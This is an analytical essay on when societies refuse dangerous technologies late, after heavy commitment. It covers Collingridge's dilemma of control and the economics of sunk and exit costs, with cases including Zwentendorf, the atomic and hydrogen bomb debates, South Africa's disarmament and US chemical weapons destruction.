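# Late refusal of dangerous technologies: historical cases and what they suggest about when to decide

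## Late refusal, stages of commitment and the dilemma of control

Austria finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, but never ran it because voters rejected it in a referendum in November 1978. Denmark never built a nuclear power station. Its government postponed licensing in 1976, and Meyer recounts in *Denmark Short Country Report* (2019) that its parliament removed nuclear power from the country's energy plans in 1985. Both countries did without nuclear electricity, but Austria had already paid for a power station by the time it decided.

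A *refusal* is a decision by a person, firm, state or group of states not to develop, use or go on using a technology because of its dangers. Such decisions recur throughout the history of dangerous technologies. A *late refusal* comes after an institution has committed itself by building the technology, deploying it or coming to depend on it. *Commitment* means the money, staff, plant, legal rights, users and backers' reputations tied to the technology's going ahead.

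The definition includes the words "because of its dangers" to exclude cases such as a company dropping a product because nobody buys it. In practice, motives are mixed. Meyer attributes the Danish decision to shifting party positions and hostile public opinion as well as worry about nuclear waste, and the legal scholar Matthijs Maas warns in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that the exact reasons for abandoning a technology are often hard to determine. A refusal also doesn't have to be permanent. The Danish energy ministry is now studying whether to lift the 1985 ban, according to World Nuclear News's *Denmark begins study on potential use of nuclear energy*.

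A *gate* is a set point at which a project stops unless someone with the power to refuse lets it continue. Planning permission is a familiar example, since a builder may not start until the council agrees. A gate differs from an ordinary review, in which work can continue while the reviewers object.

### Six stages of commitment

A rough six-stage scale is enough to describe how far a technology has got. The table uses the example of an imaginary town that adopts gas heating.

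| Stage | What happens in the town | What stopping involves |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | An engineer sketches a scheme for piping gas to houses | She puts the sketch away |
| Funded research | The council pays a laboratory to test burners and pipe joints | The council ends a contract |
| Working demonstration | One house runs on gas for a winter, and visitors come to look | The council disconnects one house and disappoints some backers |
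| Build-out | Crews dig up the streets and lay mains | The town writes off the mains and pays off the contractors |
| Use | Several thousand households cook and heat with gas | Those households need new stoves, and somebody has to pay for them |
| Dependence | New houses have no chimneys and the coal merchants have closed | Homes go cold unless a replacement arrives first |

A refusal counts as late if it comes at the build-out stage or later. The boundaries between stages are not sharp, and one technology can be at several stages at once. Denmark, for example, was running research reactors when its nuclear power stations existed only as plans. The scale measures only commitment, and people may learn of a danger at any of the six stages. The best-known argument in the field is about how the timing of that knowledge relates to the growth of commitment.

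### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set out that argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, traces it to two conditions for avoiding a technology's bad effects. Somebody must know that the technology has, or will have, such effects, and somebody must be able to change it. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote Collingridge as saying that early in a technology's development "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and that by the time those consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

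Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the drain on oil reserves. Everyone can see these effects now, but changing the car would mean changing many other things too.

Little is known about a new technology early on because it is still changing, and most of its effects appear only when people use it widely and rearrange their lives around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, adds that the benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and shared. Critics therefore have only conjecture to set against a product that promoters can already show. The article also draws on work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters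 about resources such as fisheries, where nobody knows how large a catch the stock can bear and political pressure pushes the estimate upwards. If they are right, ignorance favours going ahead.

The degree of ignorance varies, however. A new machine can pose familiar dangers, because its fumes, waste and energy use follow chemistry and physics that people already understand. Lead in petrol is an odd entry on the 1908 list for this reason, since physicians knew lead was a poison long before refiners put it in fuel. Croy similarly objects that the electric car of 1990 was also new, yet its consequences were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car had been. He thinks most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late.

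People can also learn about a technology without deploying it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a developer who learns both by pushing a technology further and by waiting. Pushing further is risky because nobody can undo the step, but waiting delays the benefits. Restraint therefore has what economists call option value, because the developer can still halt later if the technology looks too dangerous. Collingridge's argument is strongest where waiting teaches nothing and harms appear only in use.

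Technologies become hard to control later on for several reasons. Collingridge called the main one entrenchment, which happens when other technologies develop around the first and nobody can change it without changing them as well. Genus and Stirling list further obstacles that he described. Competition leads firms or states to focus on improving the technology they already have. Groups with a stake in the technology shield it from criticism, often with the help of over-optimistic experts. Large units with long lead times and specialised infrastructure are slow and expensive to alter. In energy planning, he found a loop that he named the "hedging circle". Planners build supply to meet the demand they forecast, consumers adjust to the new supply, and the forecast comes true.

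Even so, the record is better than the strongest version of the dilemma would predict. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says industrial democracies have greatly reduced environmental and safety risks, and describes a common pattern in which advocates of regulation lose the first round or two and win later. As an activity grows, its harm becomes harder to dispute, while engineers show that controls are feasible. The article concedes that this counts as success only where the delay does no lasting harm.

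Ignorance and weakness can also occur separately. In some cases, nobody could have known of the danger in time. In others, people knew early and had the power to stop but went ahead anyway, so the dilemma does not explain the delay. Telling these cases apart requires establishing what people knew at each stage and who could have acted on it.

### Five meanings of "costlier"

Refusing a technology can have at least five kinds of downsides, and refusing later does not make all of them worse.

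*Sunk cost* is money already spent that no later decision can recover. It can only grow as work proceeds. Zwentendorf cost 5.2 billion schillings to build, according to the German weekly Jungle World.

*Exit cost* is the cost of stopping itself: compensation, disposal, clean-up, and something to put in the technology's place. It is close to Collingridge's "control cost", which Genus and Stirling describe as the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Exit cost usually rises with use, and it jumps when users become so dependent that they cannot stop until a replacement is ready. Indecision can also add to it, and much of what Austria paid for Zwentendorf came after the refusal. The owners kept the idle station ready to run in the hope that politicians would change their minds, and by March 1985, when they gave up, the total had reached at least 14 billion schillings, according to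 Jungle World.

The *harm done before the refusal* consists of the deaths, injuries and damage that occur while the technology is in use. It cannot be written off like a financial loss, and compensation rarely makes up for it. It depends much more on how much the technology is used than on how much has been spent. Austria's refusal came late in terms of spending but early in terms of harm, because its reactor never started and so irradiated nobody.

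*Benefits forgone*, by contrast, tend to be greatest when refusal comes early, because it gives up everything good that the technology would have brought. The people who refuse early also know least about what those benefits would have been, so they run the greatest risk of a *false refusal*, which stops a technology that would have proved safe or worth its risks. A recent candidate is the pause in "giant AI experiments" that a number of prominent public figures called for in a 2023 letter. *Technology Speed Limits* (June 2026) judges that call premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. That judgement is provisional, since it relies on the absence of significant harm up to the time of writing. A late refusal takes away benefits too, but from people who already enjoy them, know what they are losing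 and will fight to keep them.

Fifth, a refusal becomes less likely to succeed at all the later it comes, because designs and skills spread. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than its spread, because once a technology exists, other countries can copy it and see what it is good for. *The Closing Window* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. Until someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, governments need to watch only the chip clusters large enough to train one. Once such a model exists, they must also watch every small cluster that could run it, which may be prohibitively difficult.

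The chance of successful refusal can fall even if nobody commits anything further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt work towards AI far more capable than people, cites a historical trend in which the computation needed to train a system of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 243 over five years, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough.

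The chance of a successful refusal does not fall steadily, though, and may rise from one year to the next. Visible harm can persuade a reluctant public, and upheaval can make unusual measures briefly possible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers take from the early atomic age, notes that the arrival of a transformative technology can briefly create opportunities for ambitious proposals, even if most of them fail.

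### Sunk costs before and after building

Standard economics treats a sunk cost as no reason to carry on with a project. Suppose a power station costs 5 billion to build and will bring benefits worth 8 billion once it runs. After it is built, new evidence puts the expected harm from running it at 9 billion, so running it is now 1 billion worse than leaving it idle. The 5 billion is spent either way, so the country loses 5 billion in total if it leaves the station idle and 6 billion if it runs it.

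People find this hard to accept. Heinz Stockinger, who campaigned against Zwentendorf, recalled in PLAGE's *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP* that the other side's strongest argument had been "We can't waste all that money!" A better argument for persistence is that sticking with a past decision can create stability, as IESE's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) points out. Where it does, that stability is a future benefit and should count in the decision, but the money already spent still should not.

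If the expected harm is only 5 billion, the project is worth minus 2 billion before construction (8 less 5 for the building and 5 for the harm), and nobody should start it. After construction, the building cost has already been spent, so running the station is worth plus 3 billion and the country should switch it on. A regulator deciding after construction would therefore be right to pass a station that a regulator deciding before construction would have been right to stop. Both decisions are soundly reasoned, so better reasoning will not remove this effect of commitment, which is easy to mistake for the sunk-cost fallacy.

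For someone deciding in advance when to hold a safety review, no money is sunk yet, so all of it counts. In the earlier example of the station, planners might see a one in four chance at the outset that a review will find evidence of an expected harm of 9 billion. If they hold the review after construction, they accept a one in four chance of losing 5 billion, an expected loss of 1.25 billion. A review before construction would avoid that loss. Collingridge reasoned similarly when he advised choosing options with low fixed costs where nobody knows what correcting a mistake will cost.

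The saving of 1.25 billion holds only if early reviewers would reach the same verdict as late ones. If early reviewers know less, they will let some dangerous stations through and stop some harmless ones, and each harmless station they stop costs the country 3 billion in net benefits. The value of an early gate therefore depends on how much people can find out before they build.

### Why AI researchers took up the history

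AI researchers turned to these episodes because they may face the same decision. Many of them doubted that anyone could hold back a technology as commercially and militarily rewarding as AI, and past cases offered a way to check. AI Impacts, a research group, began its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* to collect cases in which someone passed up a valuable technology out of concern that it would harm others. Korzekwa (2023) summarises the first studies in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*. Timing has since become central to the policy debate, and *An International Agreement* argues that the stop must come before anyone trains a dangerous system.

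Seven groups of cases bear on that claim about timing: nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, nuclear power, the sedative thalidomide, leaded petrol and CFC refrigerants, research on dangerous pathogens, and AI models. They range from objections to an idea on paper to the withdrawal of products in worldwide use, and some are evidence against the lesson that earlier is better. The cases are not a random sample. As Maas observes in his Verfassungsblog essay, technologies that nobody built tend to become obscure footnotes, whereas a late refusal leaves historians a factory, a stockpile or a court file.

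## The atomic and hydrogen bombs: objections before and after commitment

The earliest objection came when the atomic bomb was still an idea, and it concerned what physicists should publish. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). He lacked a suitable material until chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus at the end of 1938. If each split, or fission, released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split other nuclei, and a fast enough chain of fissions would be a bomb. Several laboratories began counting the neutrons. In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the work in Paris, and raised the idea that physicists outside Germany should keep the results secret.

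Joliot's group reported in *Nature* in March that fission released neutrons, and in April that each fission released between three and four. Between the two papers, Szilard's circle pressed Joliot by telegram to withhold his results. He replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because word of similar work had already reached American newspapers. Physicists in the United States then released the papers they had been holding back. Within days of the April article, German physicists wrote to their government about uranium explosives.

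Joliot would have lost little by staying silent except some credit for a discovery. Secrecy failed because every capable laboratory had to agree to it, and one had reasons not to. Szilard wanted to keep the bomb from Hitler, not to prevent it altogether, and later in 1939 he wrote the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged the American government to start work. Katja Grace's 2015 study of the episode, which Hatz summarises in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found that Szilard's efforts had at best limited or ambiguous success, though they probably contributed to later censorship. In 1940 Enrico Fermi withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. This may have mattered, because German physicists wrongly ruled graphite out and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians dispute how much difference it made.

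### Objections inside the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had moved to Liverpool in 1939, objected when work on building the bomb was well under way. When he first saw what fission made possible, he had tried to put it out of his mind, "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease", as The Independent quotes him. Fear of a German bomb changed his mind, and he joined the British scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, designed its weapons.

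Rotblat recalled in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985) that two things removed his reasons for working on the bomb. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. By the end of the year it was evident that Germany had given up its own bomb programme. Rotblat asked to go home and sailed on Christmas Eve.

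The laboratory's intelligence chief had meanwhile compiled a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that parts of the file were invented, and the chief conceded that it was worthless, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Colleagues who shared his doubts therefore never heard from him that he had left because of them.

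The most common reason Rotblat heard for staying on the project was curiosity. Scientists wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about use should wait until after the first test. Some hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. The majority, he thought, had no moral scruples about it and were happy to let others decide. This is one man's account after forty years, but it is evidence against the idea that spending alone kept the project going. Many scientists did want to see the work through because they had come so far, which psychologists call escalation of commitment, but curiosity would have kept them there even if the project had been cheap.

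When Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, he said the atomic bomb project had cost two billion dollars and employed 125,000 people at the peak of construction. Most of the people advising on what to do with the bomb had helped make it. The Interim Committee, set up to advise the Secretary of War, included Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen the research from Washington. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee also heard on 1 June 1945 from executives of DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide, companies that had built, equipped or run the plants.

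On the same day, the committee concluded that the army should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning (Nuclear Museum, *The Franck Report*, 2017). The physicist Arthur Compton took the news to Chicago, where he directed the project's Metallurgical Laboratory. Seven scientists there, chaired by James Franck, had finished a reply by 11 June.

In *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues expected a nuclear arms race to begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". They argued that secrecy could not prevent it, because the basic physics was common knowledge, and nobody could corner the world's uranium. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. Their estimate was close, since York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, counts four years and six weeks between the first American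 test and the first Soviet one.

Their argument against surprise use covered two cases. If international control of nuclear weapons was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust it depended on, so the United States should first show the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. If control was impossible, an arms race was coming anyway, and the United States should delay its start by showing nothing while building up a stockpile by a cheaper production process that they expected to take five or six years. Both cases count against bombing a Japanese city without warning, but the first calls for publicity and the second for concealment, so a reader who wasn't sure whether control was possible would have had trouble knowing what to do.

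Franck and colleagues also addressed the sunk-cost argument that some would make for using the bomb, that Congress and the public must have a return on so much taxpayers' money. They replied that the country had large stocks of poison gas and did not use them, so voters could understand keeping a weapon for extreme emergencies. They also said the plants could turn to power production and other peacetime work. The second reply is a proper economic answer because it shows that the plants would be worth something even if nobody dropped a bomb.

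The Interim Committee's scientific panel had four members: Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. On 16 June Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, advised telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the work before using the weapon. But they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They claimed no special competence in political and military problems. The panel was considering how to end the war, while Franck's committee was mostly concerned with what would follow it, so the two groups largely didn't address each other's arguments. The Interim Committee sided with its panel on 21 June, according to the history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

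Szilard then tried to reach Truman directly. In *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), he asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in that phase of the war, and 59 people at Chicago signed. He rewrote the petition to broaden support. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, the day after the first test, Szilard accepted that the bomb might become necessary. He asked Truman not to use it unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. This much weaker request drew 70 signatures, only eleven more than the first.

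The petition never reached Truman, to whom it was addressed. At Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, the military stopped people from circulating it, on the grounds that it revealed that a usable weapon existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of collecting signatures. The Chicago copy went through Compton and an army colonel to Groves, who according to the Nuclear Museum did not send it to the Secretary of War until August. An assistant filed it as secret, and the Secretary never saw it. Groves's letter in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (1945) shows that by 4 July he had already written to Churchill's science adviser seeking evidence against Szilard. Two later lists in the archives sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give dates of dismissal. Gene Dannen, who published the lists, infers that officials used them for retaliation.

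The objections failed partly because they came late, when commitment was already heavy, and partly because the objectors had no established channel for raising them. No rule required Truman to hear from them before the army went ahead, and the chain of command ran through the officer with the most to lose if they persuaded Truman.

### The committee's case against the hydrogen bomb

Four years later Oppenheimer and Fermi this time objected to a new weapon, and at a much earlier stage of its development. The hydrogen bomb, or "Super", would use a fission bomb to ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Physicists had worked on the theory for seven years at low priority and, as York notes, with no practical result. The research was funded, but it had no plant of its own and no working demonstration.

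The Soviet Union's first atomic test, in August 1949, made the question of whether to build a hydrogen bomb urgent. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, wrote to his fellow commissioners calling for a "quantum jump", with an effort comparable, if necessary, to the one that produced the first atomic weapons. The Commission sought advice from its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, and eight of the committee's nine members met under Oppenheimer at the end of the month.

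In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed only the Super. It wanted more effort on tactical atomic weapons and urgent studies of how to produce more fissionable material. It also strongly favoured the "booster", a fission bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to improve its efficiency. York stresses this support because later critics accused Oppenheimer of opposing nuclear weapons in general.

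Part of its case was technical. The Super would almost certainly need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that reactors would have to make, and no one could tell from theory alone whether a given design would ignite. Still, the members gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once the ignition problem was solved, the weapon's power would be limited only by the difficulty of delivering it, because one could keep adding deuterium, which is cheap. The Super had no known use outside war, and it was unclear whether it would be cheaper than fission bombs for a given area of damage.

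All eight hoped that "by one means or another" the world could avoid the weapon, and none would endorse an all-out programme, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex recommending that the country commit unconditionally to never building it. They argued that its use would slaughter a vast number of civilians, that it "might become a weapon of genocide", and that American restraint could set an example. They also argued that if the Soviets built one anyway, the United States could use its existing stock of atomic bombs for reprisals.

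Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed the minority annex. They condemned the Super more harshly than the majority did, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more conditional. They wanted the President to declare the weapon wrong and invite other nations to pledge not to develop it. They thought it highly probable that, even without inspectors, instruments outside a country could detect any programme advanced enough to reach a test. Like the majority, they would rely on the atomic stockpile if another power broke its pledge. Both annexes thus depended on the atomic arsenal the country had already built, which was part of the reason it could safely refuse the Super.

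### Truman's decision

The five commissioners divided three to two against the Super. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949), they told the President that the Commission could not finally resolve the question. He gave it to a committee of Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State; Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense; and David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, who opposed the Super.

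Supporters of the hydrogen bomb lobbied hard. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss granted that the weapon was horrible to contemplate, but observed that the atomic bomb and all war were too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and doubted that American restraint would stop the Soviets from getting it. Acheson consulted Oppenheimer and Conant and could not understand why they expected an example of restraint to influence Stalin. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, neither man ever gave solid reasons for this hope.

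According to the same essay, Acheson's draft recommendation originally included a paragraph reserving the decision on development for later, but he struck it out as a concession to Johnson. Acheson understood that trying to find out whether the bomb would work strongly implied that the government would build it if it did. Without that paragraph, nothing in the recommendation required anyone to revisit the question.

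On 31 January 1950 the three men took their two pages to Truman in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, they nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. In March a secret order made the programme an all-out effort. Very few people had taken part in the debate, and some of them knew little. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, never learned how many atomic bombs his country had.

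### The first test as a gate

The New York Review of Books essay defends Truman's decision but not the options he was given. He was choosing between going ahead with the hydrogen bomb and holding back alone. Nobody presented him with the option of seeking an agreement with Moscow that neither country would test a thermonuclear device, although the Fermi–Rabi annex contained nearly everything needed for such a proposal. There is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate, and Rabi later regretted that the committee had left the lobbying to the bomb's supporters.

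A first test is a good point at which to halt a weapon's development, for several reasons. The General Advisory Committee had explained that no experiment short of a test would add much confidence in a design, so a government that had not tested could not rely on the weapon. A large explosion is also hard to hide, and American instruments had detected the Soviet atomic test of 1949 without any access to Soviet territory. A ban on tests would have left theoretical work alone, which was sensible because nobody could have policed that work. Finally, a successful test shows every rival that the weapon can be built.

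An agreement not to test hydrogen bombs has two weaknesses. A country learns of a violation only after the violator has tested, so the agreement is safe only if the other country can catch up before the violator has a usable arsenal. Deciding which tests to ban would also have been awkward. The committee wanted to test the booster, which burns fusion fuel, and a ban on all thermonuclear reactions large enough for outsiders to detect might have covered that test too.

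By the time the proposal arrived in 1952, the technology had advanced. In the spring of 1951 a test called George produced a fusion reaction under favourable conditions. While preparing for it, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had worked out how a small fission bomb could ignite a fusion explosion of any size. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, Oppenheimer stopped opposing development of the hydrogen bomb at about this point, largely because he thought the Soviets would inevitably build one.

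He later chaired a State Department panel of consultants on disarmament. Its other members were Bush, Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment, John Dickey of Dartmouth College and Allen Dulles of the CIA, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). The Commission had scheduled the first full test for 1 November 1952, three days before a presidential election. The panel argued for postponing it to leave the decision to the new president, who could first ask the Soviets whether they would agree not to test such weapons. In September the members were so worried about a leak that they wondered whether to submit a report, according to a note in the Truman Library (1952).

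The device, code-named Mike, weighed about 80 tons, and officials expected the first thermonuclear bombs to enter the stockpile some eighteen months after a successful test. Delaying the test would therefore not have meant giving up a usable weapon, but the administration went ahead on schedule. Mike exploded with the force of ten million tons of TNT, roughly a thousand times the yield of the first atomic bombs. Bush told a government hearing in 1954 that the test had been a grave error because it ended the chance of the only kind of agreement with Russia he had thought possible.

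### Could the United States have waited?

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice in 1950. He assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint. He also assumed that the United States would have kept working on fission weapons and boosters, as the committee wanted, and would have started a crash programme on the Super only after the Soviet test of August 1953. The bomb in that test got part of its energy from fusion but yielded only a few hundred kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), no more than about the 500 kilotons of King, an American fission bomb.

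York based his estimate of the American delay on the real programme, which took about 32 months from decision to first test. The same interval counted from August 1953 ends in April 1956. York thought better computers, data from booster tests and three more years of theory would probably have shortened the work, so he gave a range starting in September 1955. He then considered two possible dates for the Soviet bomb.

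| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In the worst case, the two countries develop the hydrogen bomb within a few months of each other. York did not think those months would have mattered, because turning a prototype into a large arsenal takes years and the United States had more production capacity. In the most probable case, the Soviets take longer because, without the Mike explosion, they do not learn that a better design exists and have no fallout to analyse.

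The second of those advantages now looks doubtful. Yuli Khariton, who headed the Soviet weapons laboratory, said after the Cold War that the Soviets had got nothing useful from Mike's fallout. York's most probable case therefore depends more on the effect of the Soviets simply knowing that Mike had worked. His worst case is unaffected, because it already assumes that the Soviets would have done exactly what they did. Barton Bernstein, a historian who studied the 1952 proposal, also concluded that the United States could have afforded to wait.

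Strauss disagreed. He thought Truman had acted "in the very nick of time", and that a country that waited for the Soviet test might never have had time to match it. York's chronology makes that hard to believe. An article in The New York Review of Books makes a better objection, which is political. It accepts York's technical case but argues that no president could have escaped the heaviest political damage if he had held back alone and the Soviets had then appeared to break through. Truman's successors would have known that a delay can end a presidency even if it does no military harm.

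Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and his circle from developing it. He believed they would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness, and taken advantage of the delay.

Sakharov's evidence is compatible with York's argument, because York's worst case already assumes that the Soviets carry on, and he put the chance of preventing the superbomb at much less than even. The evidence most weakens the majority annex and its hope in the power of example. It counts less decisively against the minority's pledge, because a mutual ban that each side could check differs from a unilateral halt, and nobody offered such a ban. Stalin died in March 1953. York thought that Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who took arms limitation more seriously than their predecessors, might have been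 able to deal with a weapon that neither country had yet tested.

The case for waiting therefore holds even without optimism about Moscow, as long as the delay would have done little harm. The evidence suggests that it would have done little harm militarily. A small chance of a very large benefit seems worth a few months' risk to a country with a big lead in atomic bombs, though it might not have seemed so to a president facing an election.

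### The later bill and South Africa's exit

The American stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to a peak of 31,255 in 1967. *Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings Institution study edited by Stephen Schwartz, put the cost of the American nuclear weapons programme from 1940 to 1996 at about 5.5 trillion dollars in 1996 prices. Much of the cost of exiting the programme is still to come. In recent years the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has reported that the Energy Department's liability for cleaning up its sites exceeds 500 billion dollars.

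These sums should not be attributed to the 1950 decision or the 1952 test. Aircraft, missiles and submarines cost far more than the warheads they carried, and even without the Super the country would have had a large atomic arsenal, which the committee itself had requested. Some of the worst contamination, at the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State, began during the war. The figures show the scale of what followed once two rivals had committed themselves, and why neither could stop by dismantling a few bombs.

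South Africa was able to give up its atomic bombs after building them. By the end of the 1980s it had secretly built six and was working on a seventh. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered the programme closed. Technicians took the bombs apart in 1990 and 1991, and in July 1991 the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. De Klerk told parliament about the programme and its dismantling only in March 1993, and international inspectors then checked the records and the plants.

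This refusal came late, after the weapons were finished, but the state had little to lose by it. The programme had cost less than a billion rand. The bombs were not part of any alliance, and because they were secret, no voters or regional economies depended on them. The government had intended them mainly to alarm Western powers into helping if the country came under attack. By 1989 that danger was receding as Cuban troops left Angola and the Cold War ended, so the state largely no longer needed them.

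It is debatable whether South Africa gave up its bombs because of their dangers. De Klerk presented the decision as a step towards rejoining the world. Many observers suspect that his government did not want to hand nuclear weapons to the African National Congress, which was likely to win a free election. South Africa also kept the highly enriched uranium from the bombs and later used some of it to make medical isotopes.

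## Chemical and biological weapons: giving up a stockpile

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons and would destroy those it had. He also promised that the country would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons, but he kept the chemical stockpile to retaliate in kind. The army had destroyed the biological weapons by early 1973. It destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons on 7 July 2023.

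Both renunciations were late refusals, since the weapons already existed. One took a little over three years to carry out, while the other took decades and cost about 40 billion dollars.

The two programmes came under scrutiny together. In 1968, 5,600 sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *U.S. is destroying the last of its once-vast chemical weapons arsenal* (2023). The next year, an army plan to carry old chemical munitions to a port and sink them at sea caused a second outcry. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for a review of both programmes in April 1969. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified records, show that he did so partly to prepare for the criticism he expected.

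### Destroying the chemical weapons

The United States decided in stages to give up its chemical weapons. In 1985 Congress ordered the army to destroy its existing stock because it was obsolete, and the army planned to replace it with a newer type. In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each. In May 1991 the administration said it would destroy everything. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons worldwide, in 1993, and the Senate approved it in 1997. The treaty set a deadline of April 2007, with a possible extension of five years. The army finished in 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline.

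The estimated cost of the work grew much faster than the work itself. The figures below come from two reports by GAO, the audit office of Congress, *Chemical Weapons* (1991) and *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* (1997), and from David Warren, one of GAO's directors, in *Chemical Weapons Disposal* (1995).

| Date of estimate | Estimated cost (billion dollars) | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.7 | September 1994 |
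| 1988 | 3.1 | April 1997 |
| April 1991 | 6.5 | July 1999 |
| Mid-1995 | 11.9 | April 2004 |
| February 1996 | 12.4 | December 2004 |

By 2002 the Defense Department had approved a cost estimate of $24 billion, according to *Revised Acquisition Program Baseline Threat Assessment Chemical Demilitarization Program* (2002). John Isaacs, a disarmament campaigner, later put the cost of the whole programme at about $40 billion, an informed estimate rather than an audited figure. Axios quoted him in July 2023, according to Council for Livable World's *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile* (2023).

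Published totals also differ in what they cover. GAO's 1997 report gives a combined figure of $27.6 billion, but only $12.4 billion was for the stockpile. The rest was for buried munitions, disused factories and other leftovers, some of them from the First World War. About $1 billion of the $12.4 billion was for preparing nearby towns for an accident, which a different estimate might reasonably exclude.

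Inflation accounts for some of the growth. Consumer prices nearly tripled between 1985 and 2023, so the army's first estimate would be nearly $5 billion in 2023 dollars. The cost rose more than twentyfold before adjusting for inflation and at least eightfold after.

### Why the cost kept growing

The army's designers had built the munitions to burst on a battlefield, without considering how anyone would take them apart. At the end of 1995 the stockpile held 3.3 million items at nine sites, including rockets, shells, bombs and bulk containers. Machines had to dismantle each munition in the reverse order of its assembly and drain it. Separate furnaces then burned the agent and the explosives and cleaned the metal. One type of rocket was particularly difficult because workers could not easily remove its propellant, and the propellant's stabilizing additives were deteriorating.

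The army built its first plant on Johnston Atoll, a remote island in the Pacific, and planned to destroy 24 rockets an hour there. The best monthly average in the opening months was 13, and Warren put the average from January 1994 to May 1995 at seven. A conveyor jammed, slag built up in an incinerator and a munition exploded in a furnace. Testing took 31 months instead of the planned 16. A slow plant costs more because the army has to pay its workers and guards for more years.

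The trouble on the atoll also held up the other plants. Congress had forbidden the army to test any plant on the mainland until it had completed the tests on Johnston Atoll and analysed the results. The restriction was sensible, since an accident on a remote island would endanger far fewer people than one in Maryland. But the army had drawn up its schedule as if the prototype would work at nearly twice the speed it had achieved, so the restriction delayed the mainland tests for longer than anyone had planned.

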